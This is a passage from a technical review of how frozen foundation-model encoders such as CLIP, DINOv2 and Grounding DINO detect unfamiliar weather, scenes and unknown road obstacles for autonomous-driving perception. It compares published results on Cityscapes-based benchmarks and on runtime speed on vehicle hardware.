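Other detectors mark unfamiliar pixels instead of whole images. Keser and colleagues prefer to classify the image as a whole, partly because a shift in one part of a scene makes further, undetected shifts elsewhere more likely. They would therefore have a safety mechanism reprocess the whole image. They also argue that pixel-level detectors raise too many false alarms. A Cityscapes image has about 2.1 million pixels, so even a detector that wrongly marked only one pixel in a million would mark about two ordinary pixels per image.

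### Nineteen encoders and twelve test sets

The reference images come from the Cityscapes training set, and the familiar test images come from the Cityscapes validation set. Keser and colleagues compared 19 frozen encoders from four families. These include eight CLIP image encoders, four DINOv2 models of different sizes, and five versions of DINO, DINOv2's predecessor, which was trained on ImageNet without labels.

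The remaining two encoders come from Grounding DINO, an object detector that finds objects described in text. Despite its name, it is not a version of the DINO image encoder. It learned from images with boxes around the objects and from phrases matched to parts of an image. Its image encoder is a Swin Transformer, which compares patches within small windows and merges them from stage to stage. Keser and colleagues combined features from its last three layers so the vector covers several scales.

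They paired each encoder with five scoring methods: the average cosine similarity to the reference images, the similarity to their mean, a one-class SVM, a Gaussian mixture and a normalizing flow.

Two of the twelve test sets change the content. Lost and Found shows real hazards on German roads, such as traffic cones and fallen cargo. In Bravo-Synobj, a generative model has added new objects to Cityscapes images.

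Eight sets change the appearance. Four are Cityscapes images with light fog, dense fog, lens flare or raindrops on the lens added artificially. The other four are real photographs from the ACDC dataset, taken in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. ACDC pairs each of these photographs with a clear-weather one from the same place. Keser and colleagues used the clear-weather photographs as the reference set for these four tests, so a change of location cannot explain the scores.

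The last two sets change both content and appearance. They are the Indian Driving Dataset and the obstacle part of SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark for unusual objects on roads.

### From Indian streets to thin fog

The table gives the FPR95 of one encoder from each family, always with a normalizing flow as the score. FPR95 is the percentage of unfamiliar images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, so random guessing would give 95%.

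| What changes | Test images | Grounding DINO (Swin-B) | CLIP (ViT-B/16) | DINO (ViT-B/8) | DINOv2 (ViT-G/14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Indian Driving Dataset | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Both | SegmentMeIfYouCan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Content | Lost and Found | 16 | 34 | 59 | 46 |
| Content | Bravo-Synobj | 2 | 49 | 65 | 69 |
| Appearance | Artificial raindrops on the lens | 0 | 12 | 0 | 35 |
| Appearance | Artificial lens flare | 5 | 35 | 33 | 80 |
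| Appearance | Dense artificial fog | 0 | 10 | 9 | 54 |
| Appearance | Light artificial fog | 36 | 48 | 52 | 83 |
| Appearance | Real snow | 4 | 5 | 34 | 28 |
| Appearance | Real fog | 8 | 7 | 35 | 46 |
| Appearance | Night | 2 | 16 | 27 | 31 |
| Appearance | Real rain | 35 | 25 | 58 | 58 |

The combined shifts are easy to detect. With every encoder in the paper's main comparison except the original DINO, the detector accepted at most 5% of these images as familiar, whether it scored them with a flow or a Gaussian mixture. But this is little evidence that it can detect unknown objects, since an Indian street looks different from a German one even when it contains only cars.

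Lost and Found is harder. With the best score for each family, Grounding DINO accepted 16% of the images, CLIP 23%, DINOv2 30% and DINO 45%. These results are surprisingly good for small objects, given how poorly image-level vectors did on small lesions. However, Lost and Found was recorded separately from Cityscapes, and other differences between the two datasets may have helped.

Bravo-Synobj keeps the original Cityscapes scene around each new object. The best FPR95 on this set was 2% for Grounding DINO, 42% for CLIP, 59% for DINO and 63% for DINOv2, so three of the four families did worse than on the real hazards. Grounding DINO's result may be partly due to traces left by the image generator. CLIP's largest ResNet, with a Gaussian mixture, had an AUROC of 94% on both sets, but its FPR95 was 23% on the real hazards and 53% on Bravo-Synobj. Most of the new objects must have been easy for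 it to detect, while a sizeable minority barely changed the score.

The effect of a shift's strength is clearest in fog. Grounding DINO with a flow accepted no images in dense fog but 36% in light fog, the lowest rate in the main comparison. The highest rate in light fog was 92%, for a large DINOv2 with a Gaussian mixture, which is almost as bad as guessing. DINOv2's best result in light fog, across all model sizes and scores, was 77%.

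On medical images, frozen features detected a changed appearance much more reliably than new content. The pattern was less consistent on roads, where the best detector missed more images in thin fog and real rain than in either set of new objects. Artificial fog allows an especially clean comparison because the scenes stay the same, and they became harder to detect as the fog thinned.

Grounding DINO flagged every image with artificial drops on the lens as unfamiliar, but missed about a third of ACDC's rain images, which mostly show wet roads after the rain has stopped. Keser and colleagues conclude that the encoders may respond more to changes at the camera than to changes in the scene. The other results do not support this well. CLIP's largest ResNet missed 47% of the images with lens flare, which is a change at the camera, but only 3% of those with real snow.

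The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of encoder. With Grounding DINO's Swin-B, average cosine similarity accepted 83% of the Bravo-Synobj images as familiar, a Gaussian mixture 58% and a flow 2%. The features therefore contained evidence of the new objects, but probably in directions that add little to a cosine similarity. A flow is not always the best choice. With DINOv2 features on Lost and Found, average similarity accepted 30% of the images and a flow accepted 46%.

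The best figure for each family is somewhat optimistic. Nobody can tell which of the 95 combinations of encoder and score will do best on a test set without trying them on its unfamiliar images, but a car maker has to choose one in advance. Grounding DINO's Swin-B with a flow is the safest choice on this evidence, since it had the lowest or joint lowest rate in ten of the table's twelve rows.

Larger encoders were not reliably better. Keser and colleagues suggest that architecture matters more than size, citing their results on images of real rain. When scored by average similarity, CLIP's largest ViT accepted 41% of these images and its largest ResNet accepted 17%. With a flow, the two encoders accepted 23% and 22%, so the difference came mostly from how well average similarity suited each encoder's features.

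Cutting the image into smaller patches might help an encoder detect small objects. On Lost and Found, with a Gaussian mixture, reducing the patch width from 16 to 8 pixels lowered FPR95 from 55% to 45% for the base-size DINO but made no difference for the small DINO.

### Standard detectors and ImageNet-trained twins

Keser and colleagues also tested seven standard detectors that use the driving system's own network. This network, DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-50 encoder trained on Cityscapes, assigns every pixel a class such as road or car. Six of the seven detectors wrongly accepted as familiar at least 60% of the Lost and Found images and at least 88% of the dense-fog images.

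The exception was GradNorm, which uses the size of a gradient to measure how strongly the difference between the network's output probabilities and a uniform distribution depends on the network's weights. It accepted only 6% of the dense-fog images and none of those with raindrops on the lens. It was much weaker on new objects, accepting 43% of the Lost and Found images and 94% of those in Bravo-Synobj.

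Detecting dense fog therefore does not require a foundation model. But GradNorm needs access to the network's weights, which a car maker that buys its perception software may not have. A detector built on a separate encoder needs only the camera image.

The standard methods were also at some disadvantage because most of them come from image classification, where a network gives one answer per image. A segmentation network gives one per pixel, so millions of pixel scores had to be reduced to one number. This step may have discarded much of the evidence, since the energy score had an AUROC of 49% even in dense fog, which alters almost every pixel.

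Keser and colleagues repeated the test with encoders that had the same architecture but were trained only on ImageNet, to find out what broad pretraining adds. The table again gives FPR95 in percent.

| Network and score | Lost and Found | Bravo-Synobj | Dense fog | Raindrops on the lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+, kNN | 78 | 91 | 88 | 94 |
| DeepLabV3+, GradNorm | 43 | 94 | 6 | 0 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, flow | 63 | 74 | 25 | 12 |
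| CLIP ResNet-50, flow | 52 | 57 | 23 | 16 |
| ImageNet Swin-B, flow | 44 | 53 | 35 | 5 |
| Grounding DINO Swin-B, flow | 16 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

GradNorm detected fog better than kNN, although both used the same network trained on Cityscapes. The network therefore still contained information that could distinguish foggy scenes, but the distances between feature vectors, which kNN relies on, did not reveal it.

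The paper's comparison gives CLIP's ResNet-50 an FPR95 of 53% in dense fog, which would make it far worse than the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. The supplement's full results give 23%, as in the table above, and list 53% for the one-class SVM, so the 53% looks like a copying error. With a flow, the two encoders perform about equally, but with a Gaussian mixture the ImageNet encoder was better, at 28% against CLIP's 47%.

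Keser and colleagues conclude that ImageNet training is enough for detecting unfamiliar weather, but that foundation models are clearly better at detecting new objects. The ResNet-50 results and the Swin-B results on new objects fit this conclusion. In dense fog, however, the Swin-B trained on ImageNet accepted 35% of the images as familiar, while the Swin-B from Grounding DINO accepted none.

The Swin comparison also weakens Keser and colleagues' explanation that Grounding DINO succeeds on new objects because of the Swin Transformer's hierarchical design. An encoder with that design, trained on ImageNet and paired with the same flow, accepted 53% of the Bravo-Synobj images as familiar. Grounding DINO more likely succeeds because it learned to locate objects from object boxes, which CLIP and DINOv2 did not. The use of three layers may also have helped.

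The advantage on new objects nearly disappears for large ViTs. On Lost and Found, the best result was 39% for an ImageNet-trained ViT-L and 41% for CLIP's ViT-L. Broad pretraining alone is not enough to make an encoder better at this task.

Features learned from the reference images alone performed much worse. Keser and colleagues trained autoencoders on Cityscapes and used the compressed vectors as features. Every version still accepted at least 81% of the images with raindrops on the lens as familiar.

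### Why does DINOv2 trail here?

DINOv2's poor performance is unexpected, because Zhao and colleagues found that it beat CLIP-type encoders by a wide margin with ImageNet as the reference set. They also found that it separated 11 fine-grained categories, drawn from three broader groups, more clearly than CLIP did.

Part of the reason is that Zhao and colleagues' test images mostly show new content, whereas eight of Keser and colleagues' twelve sets change only the appearance. The kind of change strongly affected how DINOv2 compared with the original DINO. On Lost and Found, DINOv2's best result was 30% and DINO's was 45%, but in dense fog DINOv2 reached 48% and DINO 9%. This does not explain everything, because DINOv2 also did poorly on Bravo-Synobj, where the content changes.

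One hypothesis is that DINOv2 has learned to ignore changes in appearance. It was trained to match views of the same picture that differed in colour and sharpness, among other things, so it may also treat a clear street and a slightly foggy one as equivalent.

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*. They trained linear classifiers on the features of 47 frozen encoders to predict how an image had been processed. With the best CLIP-type models, the classifiers recognised the level of JPEG compression, the amount of sharpening and the amount of resizing with more than 80% accuracy. Self-supervised encoders, including DINO and DINOv2, generally retained the least of this information.

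The features showed a similar pattern for camera type. Ramos and colleagues checked whether each photograph's ten nearest neighbours in feature space came from the same type of camera (smartphone or other). The share that did was 70.0% with a large CLIP model and 54.1% with a large DINOv2.

These comparisons do not establish the cause, because CLIP and DINOv2 differ in much more than their image alterations. Ramos and colleagues therefore trained a CLIP-type model with and without such alterations, and training on altered images reduced the traces of processing in its features. This is direct evidence that the alterations matter, though Ramos and colleagues say they cannot identify the source of the traces in existing models. They also did not test fog.

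The original DINO's results suggest that learned invariance to colour and blur does not fully explain why DINOv2 missed dense fog. DINO is also self-supervised, and Ramos and colleagues put it in the same heavily augmented group as DINOv2, yet it detected the fog about as well as CLIP did. DINOv2 differs from DINO in having a much larger training set and in having to predict hidden patches. Either difference could contribute, but no experiment so far has separated their effects.

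Keser and colleagues report that DINOv2's training set included both Cityscapes and ACDC, but this does not seem to have given it an advantage. They take its weak results as a sign that their best scores, which came from other encoders, do not depend on those encoders having been trained on the test data.

Stability under changing weather is useful for driving itself, whatever its cause. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this with DINOv3 in *The Constant Eye*. They used an image generator to redraw 2,304 driving scenes in ten styles, such as heavy snow, dusk and motion blur, while keeping the road layout almost unchanged. They then measured how well three planners, the programs that choose a car's path, performed in five of these styles.

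With their usual encoders, the planners' scores fell by 10.1%, 7.9% and 5.8% in the new styles. The score combines safety measures, such as collisions and staying on the road, with progress and comfort. With a frozen DINOv3 encoder, the scores fell by only 1.0%, 0.7% and 0.7%, although these versions were not trained on the new styles. Freezing the encoder was important. When Wang and colleagues retrained a smaller DINOv3 together with one of the planners, that planner's score fell by 7.5%, compared with 2.2% with the encoder frozen.

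The features could have moved in directions that don't affect the planner, so a steady planner does not prove that they stayed the same. Wang and colleagues also plotted the patch features of a single scene in every style, and features from the same spot stayed close together. This supports the idea that weather has little effect on the features of DINO-type encoders, but the plot shows patch features rather than the image-level vectors used for monitoring, and it comes from a newer model than the one that missed the fog.

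If DINOv2 behaves the same way, the property that makes it a good encoder for driving also makes it a poor monitor for another network. The segmentation network in Keser and colleagues' study learned only from Cityscapes and may well fail in fog that barely changes DINOv2's features. A monitor needs to be sensitive to the changes that harm the system it protects, and these may differ from the changes that would harm its own encoder.

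### Filtering out unfamiliar images

Detecting a shift is useful only if it helps to prevent errors. Keser and colleagues tested whether it does, using three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes and applied to Indian street scenes. They ranked the Indian images by familiarity using Grounding DINO's Swin-B with a flow, then measured the networks' accuracy on only the most familiar 75%, 50% or 25%.

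They used mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, intersection over union is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the correct labels assign to the class, divided by the number that either assigns to it. mIoU is the average over all classes.

| Indian images kept | DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-50 | With ResNet-101 | With MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6 | 45.9 | 34.2 |
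| Most familiar 75% | 44.7 | 46.8 | 35.4 |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.9 | 48.4 | 36.6 |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.4 | 50.5 | 38.4 |

Accuracy rose at every step for all three networks, although the detector had no access to them. An image's familiarity to a separate encoder therefore gives some indication of whether a driving network will fail on it, even when all the images come from a country the network was not trained on.

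The gain is modest given how many images the filter discards. Discarding three quarters of them raised the ResNet-50 network's mIoU by 5.8 points, but its mean accuracy per class by only 2.4 points, from 62.8% to 65.2%. For the other two networks, mean accuracy per class fell slightly when the filter kept a quarter of the images instead of half. The test also lacks a comparison with the obvious alternative, ranking the images by the segmentation network's own confidence.

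At the usual threshold, the same detector rejected almost every Indian image, so a car using it in India would have raised the alarm almost constantly. Keser and colleagues had to set a far more lenient cut-off to keep a quarter of the images. They showed that the score can rank unfamiliar images by difficulty.

That threshold would be hard to use in practice, even on familiar roads. Swin-B processes about 16 full-size images per second on an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre graphics card, so flagging 5% of familiar images would produce roughly 0.8 false alarms per second. A stricter rule, such as requiring an alarm in several successive images, would reduce them, but FPR95 does not measure how many real shifts such a rule would still catch.

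The smaller Swin-T encoder is faster, at about 27 images per second. It did equally well on Lost and Found but classified 20% of the Bravo-Synobj images as familiar, compared with 2% for the larger encoder. CLIP's fastest encoders process more than 63 images per second. Keser and colleagues also suggest checking only every few frames or shrinking the images first, but shrinking could remove the small objects that are already hard to detect.

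The test does not show what the car should do after an alarm. Keser and colleagues acknowledge that removing an image from the calculation amounts to assuming that a perfectly reliable driver takes over at once. They mention stopping the car or consulting a slower, more accurate model as alternatives, but did not test either.

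## Can the same features find a single unknown object on the road?

A detector can locate an unknown object by scoring the vector of each patch separately, since flagging the whole image does not show where the object is. The result is a grid of novelty scores, which software enlarges to the size of the image to make a map.

DINOv2 produces one feature vector for each patch of 14 by 14 pixels, so an image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels gives a coarse grid of 146 × 73 = 10,658 vectors. If the camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a cow two metres long is 200 pixels wide at a distance of 20 metres and spans about 14 patches. A box 30 centimetres wide covers 30 pixels at the same distance and only 12 at 50 metres, which is less than one patch. A detector that uses these features may therefore miss the box even if it can find the cow.

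In this section, FPR95 is the share of ordinary pixels that a detector flags when it catches 95% of the unknown ones. Keser and colleagues applied it to whole images instead of pixels.

### A handful of examples per class

PROWL is the simplest of these detectors because it requires no training. Sinhamahapatra, Schwaiger and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Dino*, built it on the small version of DINOv2. For each of the 19 Cityscapes classes, they took 5 to 20 objects outlined by hand, averaged the patch features inside each outline, and stored each average as a prototype. With 20 prototypes per class, PROWL stores 380 vectors in total.

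To score a new image, PROWL finds the highest cosine similarity v between each patch and any prototype. It then rescales the similarities and reverses them, so that a high value means an unfamiliar patch:

w = 1 − (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min)

By default, PROWL flags everything with w above 0.55. If v_min and v_max come from the image itself, as the formula suggests, whether a patch is flagged depends on the rest of the scene. In an ordinary street scene with similarities between 0.5 and 0.9, a patch at 0.65 gets w = 0.63 and is flagged. If a very strange object elsewhere in the scene lowers the minimum to 0.1, the same patch gets w = 0.31 and is not flagged. The least familiar patch would always get w = 1, so PROWL would flag something in every image, even an ordinary one.

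Sinhamahapatra and colleagues reduce such false alarms with CutLER, a separate model that outlines foreground objects without naming them. PROWL then flags an object only if most of the pixels inside its outline are unfamiliar. On RoadObstacle, a dataset of small obstacles on the road, this raised average precision (AP) from 11.1% to 73.5% and cut FPR95 from 47.0% to 5.6%.

The outlines matter even more when the list of known classes is incomplete. For railway scenes, the researchers stored prototypes for only six classes, which did not include vegetation or buildings. Plain PROWL flagged both as unknown, and its detections had an intersection over union of 8.0% with the real unknown objects. Adding CutLER raised this to 83.3%. However, PROWL cannot flag an object as a whole if CutLER has not outlined it.

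### A thousand examples per class

A few average vectors describe a class like "car" poorly, because a patch may show a wheel, a windscreen or a number plate. *PixOOD* (Vojíř, Šochman and Matas, European Conference on Computer Vision, 2024) instead stores up to 1,000 representative vectors per class. It uses the large version of DINOv2, whose vectors have 1,024 numbers each, so 19 classes take up to 19.5 million numbers.

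PixOOD learns the representatives from all the training patches of a class. With xᵢ as a patch's vector and cₖ as a representative, training minimises

L = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ w(k, i) · [‖xᵢ − cₖ‖ / βₖ + log βₖ]

The weights w(k, i) add up to one for each patch and are largest for the nearest representatives. Each patch influences several representatives at first, and increasingly only the closest as training goes on. The scale βₖ lets a representative cover a wide area where patches are sparse and a narrow one where they are dense. Ordinary k-means clustering squares the distance, but this algorithm does not, so a few odd patches have less influence. If a representative attracts too few patches, the algorithm restarts it at a random patch.

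A new patch then goes through these steps:

1. The frozen encoder produces the patch's vector x.
2. For each class, PixOOD computes the distance d from x to the nearest representative.
3. A small classifier, trained on the same labelled patches, gives the class a raw score l.
4. PixOOD compares the pair z = (l, d) with two Gaussians. One describes the training patches of that class. The other is very broad and stands in for unknown objects. The ratio of the two densities is r(z).
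5. The novelty score is 1 − F(r), where F(r) is the share of the class's training patches with a ratio no higher than r. A score of 0.95 means that only 5% of them look this unusual.

The encoder needs no training, but the representatives and the classifier must be trained with pixel labels. Vojíř and colleagues used no images of unknown objects because they think any such sample builds in an assumption about what an anomaly looks like.

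The calibrated score is easier to interpret than a raw distance, but at a threshold of 0.95, an image with 10,658 ordinary patches would still produce more than 500 false alarms.

In a longer journal version, also called *PixOOD*, Vojíř, Šochman and Matas (2025) measured what each part contributes. Averaged over three road datasets, the classifier's confidence alone gave an AP of 73.9%, the distance alone 81.1%, and the two together 94.8%. Replacing the 1,000 representatives with one average per class lowered the AP to 88.1%. Leaving out a step that interpolates between patch features before scoring lowered the AP to 92.1%.

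PixOOD was among the best detectors of its time. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) lists it with an AP of 85.1% on a filtered version of Lost and Found, the highest in its comparison. On a second set, which includes night and snow scenes, PixOOD reached 88.9%.

Good features alone do not explain these results. Shoeb and colleagues attached an ordinary segmentation network to DINOv2 and used the network's largest raw class score as a measure of familiarity. This simple method achieved 60.2% on Lost and Found and 42.7% on the second set. The change in appearance seems to have reduced its performance much more than PixOOD's.

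DINOv2 also does better relative to CLIP on this task than it did on whole images. Shoeb and colleagues report that, in the work on UEM, another detector of unknown road objects, DINOv2's features modelled such objects better than CLIP's did. Insensitivity to fog is a weakness when a detector should report fog, but it may help when the detector should ignore the weather and find the object.

### Outside the road region

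Most of these scores count only pixels inside a road region marked by hand, which a car doesn't have while driving. False detections outside that region, such as on a tree or a shop window, don't lower the score.

de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, tested both conditions on the 1,203 Lost and Found images. They replaced the large DINOv2 with the small one and also tried a small DINOv3. The table gives AP and FPR95 in percent.

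| Encoder | AP, road only | FPR95, road only | AP, whole frame | FPR95, whole frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | 87.5 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 70.5 |
| DINOv3, small | 78.9 | 14.6 | 0.3 | 62.1 |

On road pixels alone, the small DINOv2 did as well as the large one had in earlier tests. Over the whole frame, the detector produced so many false positives beside the road that AP fell to 0.2%. That may be little better than guessing, because ranking the pixels at random gives an AP equal to the share of pixels that unknown objects fill, and that share is tiny in Lost and Found.

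The collapse is avoidable. PixOOD has several ways to combine its class scores, and Vojíř and colleagues compared them on the older Road Anomaly dataset and on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, a related set of road images. Their best score for road-only tests, which treats only road and sidewalk as familiar, averaged 95.0% on the road but 25.8% on the whole image, as one would expect if it counts every house as unfamiliar. A unified version, which pools all 19 classes before calibrating the score, averaged 87.0% on the road and 76.8% on the whole image.

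It isn't clear why de Martino and colleagues lost so much more. Their formula accepts a patch if it fits any of the 19 classes well, and the corresponding version in Vojíř and colleagues' comparison still averaged 51.6% on whole images. The FPR95 of 70.5% looks more like that of the road-and-sidewalk score, which was 59.4% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found. De Martino and colleagues did not test the unified version, so their result is a reason for caution about one configuration and doesn't establish a limit on what patch features can do.

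Even the unified version would raise too many false alarms at a high detection rate. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, its false-positive rate at 95% detection (FPR95) was 4.8% over the whole image. If unknown objects filled 0.2% of the pixels, it would flag about 25 ordinary pixels for every unknown pixel it caught.

### Methods without extra training

PixOOD needs a training run for each new set of classes, and several groups have tried to avoid one. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models* (Nayal, Salloum and colleagues, 2025) starts from InternImage, a large convolutional network already trained on labelled images to assign the Cityscapes classes to pixels in road scenes. "Training-free" means that the method needs no further training.

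The method groups the features of each image into five clusters. It marks a whole cluster as unknown if the network's highest raw class score is below 1.5 for more than 30% of the cluster's pixels. On the 60 images of Road Anomaly, the method had an AP of 50.0% and an FPR95 of 61.6%. OodDINO, the best of the trained systems in the same comparison, had an AP of 95.2% and an FPR95 of 2.1%.

Clustering is probably a bigger handicap than the lack of training. In the same comparison, cDNP, which Nayal and colleagues also class as training-free, reached 85.6% and 9.8%. It uses a network trained for segmentation and measures how far a patch's features lie from their nearest neighbours among familiar ones. With only five clusters, a small object will usually share one with the road around it. A 30-by-30-pixel box, for example, fills about 0.04% of a Cityscapes-sized image. Nayal and colleagues report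 that larger objects remained detectable when the number of clusters was varied.

Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026), in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, avoid a list of classes altogether. They use SAM 2, a foundation model that outlines whatever a user points at, and make it outline the road. The prompt is the same for every image: three points near the bottom that belong to the road, two near the top that do not, and a box around the lower 70%. With ℓ as SAM 2's raw road score for a pixel and σ as the function that turns it into a probability, the novelty score is

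s = 1 − σ(ℓ)

An object on the road appears as a hole in the outline. Using the box raised average precision on Lost and Found from 24.5% to 71.1%.

Manhole covers, lane markings and shadows also leave holes, and this is where depth comes in. A second foundation model, Depth Anything V2, estimates relative depth at every pixel from the single camera image. For each suspicious region C, the method takes a ring R of road pixels around it and computes

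Δ = |median depth in C − median depth in R|

Depths in each image run from 0 to 1. If Δ is below 0.001, the method treats the region as flush with the road and discards it.

The depth check therefore only removes detections and cannot recover an object that SAM 2 missed. It also leaves the pixel scores and their AP unchanged. It improves the object-level F1, which rises when a detector finds more real objects or makes fewer false detections. On videos of street obstacles, F1 rose from 23.0% to 33.7%. On Lost and Found, where flat false alarms were apparently less of a problem, it rose only from 48.9% to 49.6%.

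The depth check may also discard a real hazard that lies flat, such as a spill or a thin sheet of debris. Varghese and colleagues accept this because they think flat objects are usually less dangerous than ones that stick out.

The complete method had an AP of 71.5% and an FPR95 of 3.2% on Lost and Found, and 51.3% and 3.8% on RoadObstacle. On RoadAnomaly, where unknown objects can be anywhere in the scene, its AP fell to 14.6%. Varghese and colleagues point out that they designed it only for objects on the road. The formula gives a high score to anything that isn't road, so a tree beside the road gets a high score, as an elephant does.

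### Class names as extra evidence

Comparing image regions with text is another way to prevent false alarms outside the road. An oddly shaped cloud may look unlike the clouds in Cityscapes, but it still matches the word "sky". VL4AD, a 2024 method that Varghese and colleagues cite, already used vision-language models for pixel-level detection.

*Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduced VL-Anomaly, a newer version of the idea. Because CLIP's text vectors do not automatically fit the features of a segmentation network, VL-Anomaly trains an extra module that pulls each pixel's features towards the text vector of its correct class. It also learns the wording of the prompts, as 16 vectors placed before the class name.

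The final score combines three measures of how well a pixel fits class k:

S = 1 − maxₖ (0.7 · confidence + 0.2 · text similarity + 0.1 · image similarity)

The confidence comes from the segmentation network. The text similarity compares the pixel's adjusted features with the prompt. The image similarity compares CLIP's summary of the whole picture with the prompt, so it is the same for every pixel and cannot locate an object by itself. He et al. set the three weights by hand after looking at several datasets.

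VL-Anomaly's gains over Mask2Anomaly, the detector He and colleagues built it on, depend on the test. Both were also trained on pasted-in example outliers. Each cell in the table gives AP and then FPR95, in percent. RoadAnomaly21 is the successor to Road Anomaly.

| Test set | Mask2Anomaly | VL-Anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Road Anomaly | 79.7 / 13.2 | 79.2 / 12.9 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 88.7 / 14.6 | 95.1 / 3.5 |
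| RoadObstacle | 93.3 / 0.2 | 91.0 / 0.6 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 46.0 / 4.4 | 69.5 / 8.4 |

Text helped most clearly on RoadAnomaly21, but He and colleagues had labels for only ten of its images. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, AP rose by 23.5 points, but FPR95 nearly doubled. AP can improve while FPR95 gets worse because AP is higher when a detector ranks clear cases at the top, while FPR95 depends on the most difficult unknown pixels. VL-Anomaly's confident detections were more reliable, but it raised more false alarms when it had to find 95% of the unknown pixels.

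Most of the AP gain came from matching pixels with text. Without the whole-image similarity, AP was 69.7% and FPR95 was 9.2%. Adding it slightly reduced false positives but did not improve AP.

### Learning ordinary scenes without labels

Factories find scratches and missing parts with a related family of methods, which learn from unlabelled pictures what a normal product looks like. In *AD4AD*, Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026) tested eight of these methods on AnoVox, a simulated driving dataset with 1,850 frames from ten road scenes. About 15% of the frames contain an unexpected object.

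Genilotti and colleagues used two convolutional networks and two compact vision transformers from the DeiT family as encoders, rather than CLIP or DINOv2. Their study therefore shows what is possible without a large foundation model.

Most methods recognised which frames contained an object, with an AUROC above 90% for at least one encoder, but locating the object was harder. PatchCore, which compares each patch with its nearest stored neighbours, had a whole-image AUROC of 99% with every encoder but a pixel AP between 2% and 9%. Genilotti and colleagues attribute the low pixel AP to its memory, which does not account for where in the image a patch came from. That may explain the poor localisation, but not how PatchCore recognised the right frames. With only ten scenes, those frames may have differed from the others in ways besides the object.

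PaDiM accounts for position by fitting a separate Gaussian at each place in the image, and its AP reached 46%. The best results were 68% for CFA, which adapts stored patch features to tighten the clusters of normal ones, and 66% for Dinomaly.

Dinomaly resembles MaRS, the medical detector that scores reconstruction errors. Dinomaly keeps the encoder frozen and trains a decoder to reproduce the encoder's patch features on normal images. Shrinking the encoder to the smallest DeiT left the AP at 66%. Genilotti and colleagues credit self-supervised features for this result, although DeiT encoders normally learn from labelled images.

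Dinomaly's maps tended to miss very small or distant objects, and on curves they sometimes marked the wrong area. Both failures matter on real roads, which are also more varied than the ten simulated scenes.

### Large oddities and small hazards

Several of these methods have results on both larger and small objects. The next table gives AP and then FPR95, in percent. The larger objects, such as animals and carriages, come from Road Anomaly or RoadAnomaly21, and the small ones come from RoadObstacle or Fishyscapes Lost and Found. The datasets differ between rows, so each row is best read on its own.

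| Method | Larger, odd objects | Small obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| PROWL, patches only | 46.0 / 26.6 | 11.1 / 47.0 |
| PROWL with CutLER | 75.3 / 1.8 | 73.5 / 5.6 |
| PixOOD, unified, whole image | 84.1 / 10.9 | 69.4 / 4.8 |
| VL-Anomaly | 79.2 / 12.9 | 69.5 / 8.4 |
| SAM 2 road score | 14.6 / 69.7 | 51.3 / 3.8 |

AP is lower on small obstacles in every row but the last, but FPR95 is better for PixOOD and VL-Anomaly. Part of the drop in AP is arithmetic, because small obstacles fill fewer pixels. The small obstacles lie on fairly plain roads, while the larger objects often appear in unusual surroundings that can cause false alarms.

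The trade-off is clearer in PROWL, where CutLER worked best with a strict confidence threshold of 0.7 for the larger objects and a lenient one of 0.2 for the small obstacles. A car can use only one threshold at a time, and the lenient one finds more small objects but also outlines more things that are not objects.

A detector can also score well on pixels while missing most objects. Suppose a test set contains one unknown object of 100 by 100 pixels and nine that are 10 by 10 pixels each. A detector that finds only the large object detects 92% of the unknown pixels but only 10% of the unknown objects.

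Shoeb and colleagues therefore also report object-level F1. On Lost and Found, PixOOD ranked pixels far better than the simple raw-score detector on DINOv2, with an AP 25 points higher, but it was hardly better at finding complete objects, with an F1 of 44.4% against 41.3%. Its detections mostly lay on real obstacles but covered them poorly. A system trained with example outliers reached an F1 of 72.6% with a slightly lower AP than PixOOD's, so a high AP on this set does not guarantee that a detector finds the objects.

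Post-processing can remove small hazards too. Varghese and colleagues suppress noise by discarding every region smaller than 200 pixels, about the area of one DINOv2 patch. In the focal-length example, a square box 30 centimetres wide would cover 144 pixels at 50 metres, so the filter would delete it even if SAM 2 had marked it perfectly.

### Speed on vehicle hardware

De Martino and colleagues ran the original PixOOD software on a Jetson AGX Orin, an NVIDIA computer for vehicles and robots. It processed 4.26 frames per second against a target of 25, even with the small DINOv2 and images reduced to 640 pixels on the longer side. At that rate, a car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour moves about 6.5 metres between frames.

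The main obstacle to speed was the novelty scoring, not the encoder. For each frame, the original software moved data from the GPU to the CPU and computed the scores there, one class at a time. De Martino and colleagues moved this step to the GPU, which cut the time per frame from 235 to 62 milliseconds. For the final version, they computed the scores in advance on a grid of 200 by 200 points per class, so the detector only has to look them up. Compiling the whole pipeline for the hardware brought the time down to 13 milliseconds, or 75 frames per second. These times exclude loading and preparing the image.

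The 87.5% AP on Lost and Found came from full-size images, not this fast setting. De Martino and colleagues measured accuracy at lower resolutions on railway scenes with artificially added obstacles, evaluating the whole frame. The table lists those results alongside the compiled version's speed on the Jetson, where they measured it.

| Encoder | Longer side, in pixels | AP (%) | FPR95 (%) | Frames per second |
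|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | 1,792 | 43.6 | 30.1 | – |
| DINOv2, small | 896 | 46.8 | 31.6 | 35.5 |
| DINOv2, small | 640 | 39.5 | 37.4 | 75.1 |
| DINOv3, small | 1,792 | 56.8 | 29.8 | – |
| DINOv3, small | 896 | 24.9 | 45.6 | 19.7 |
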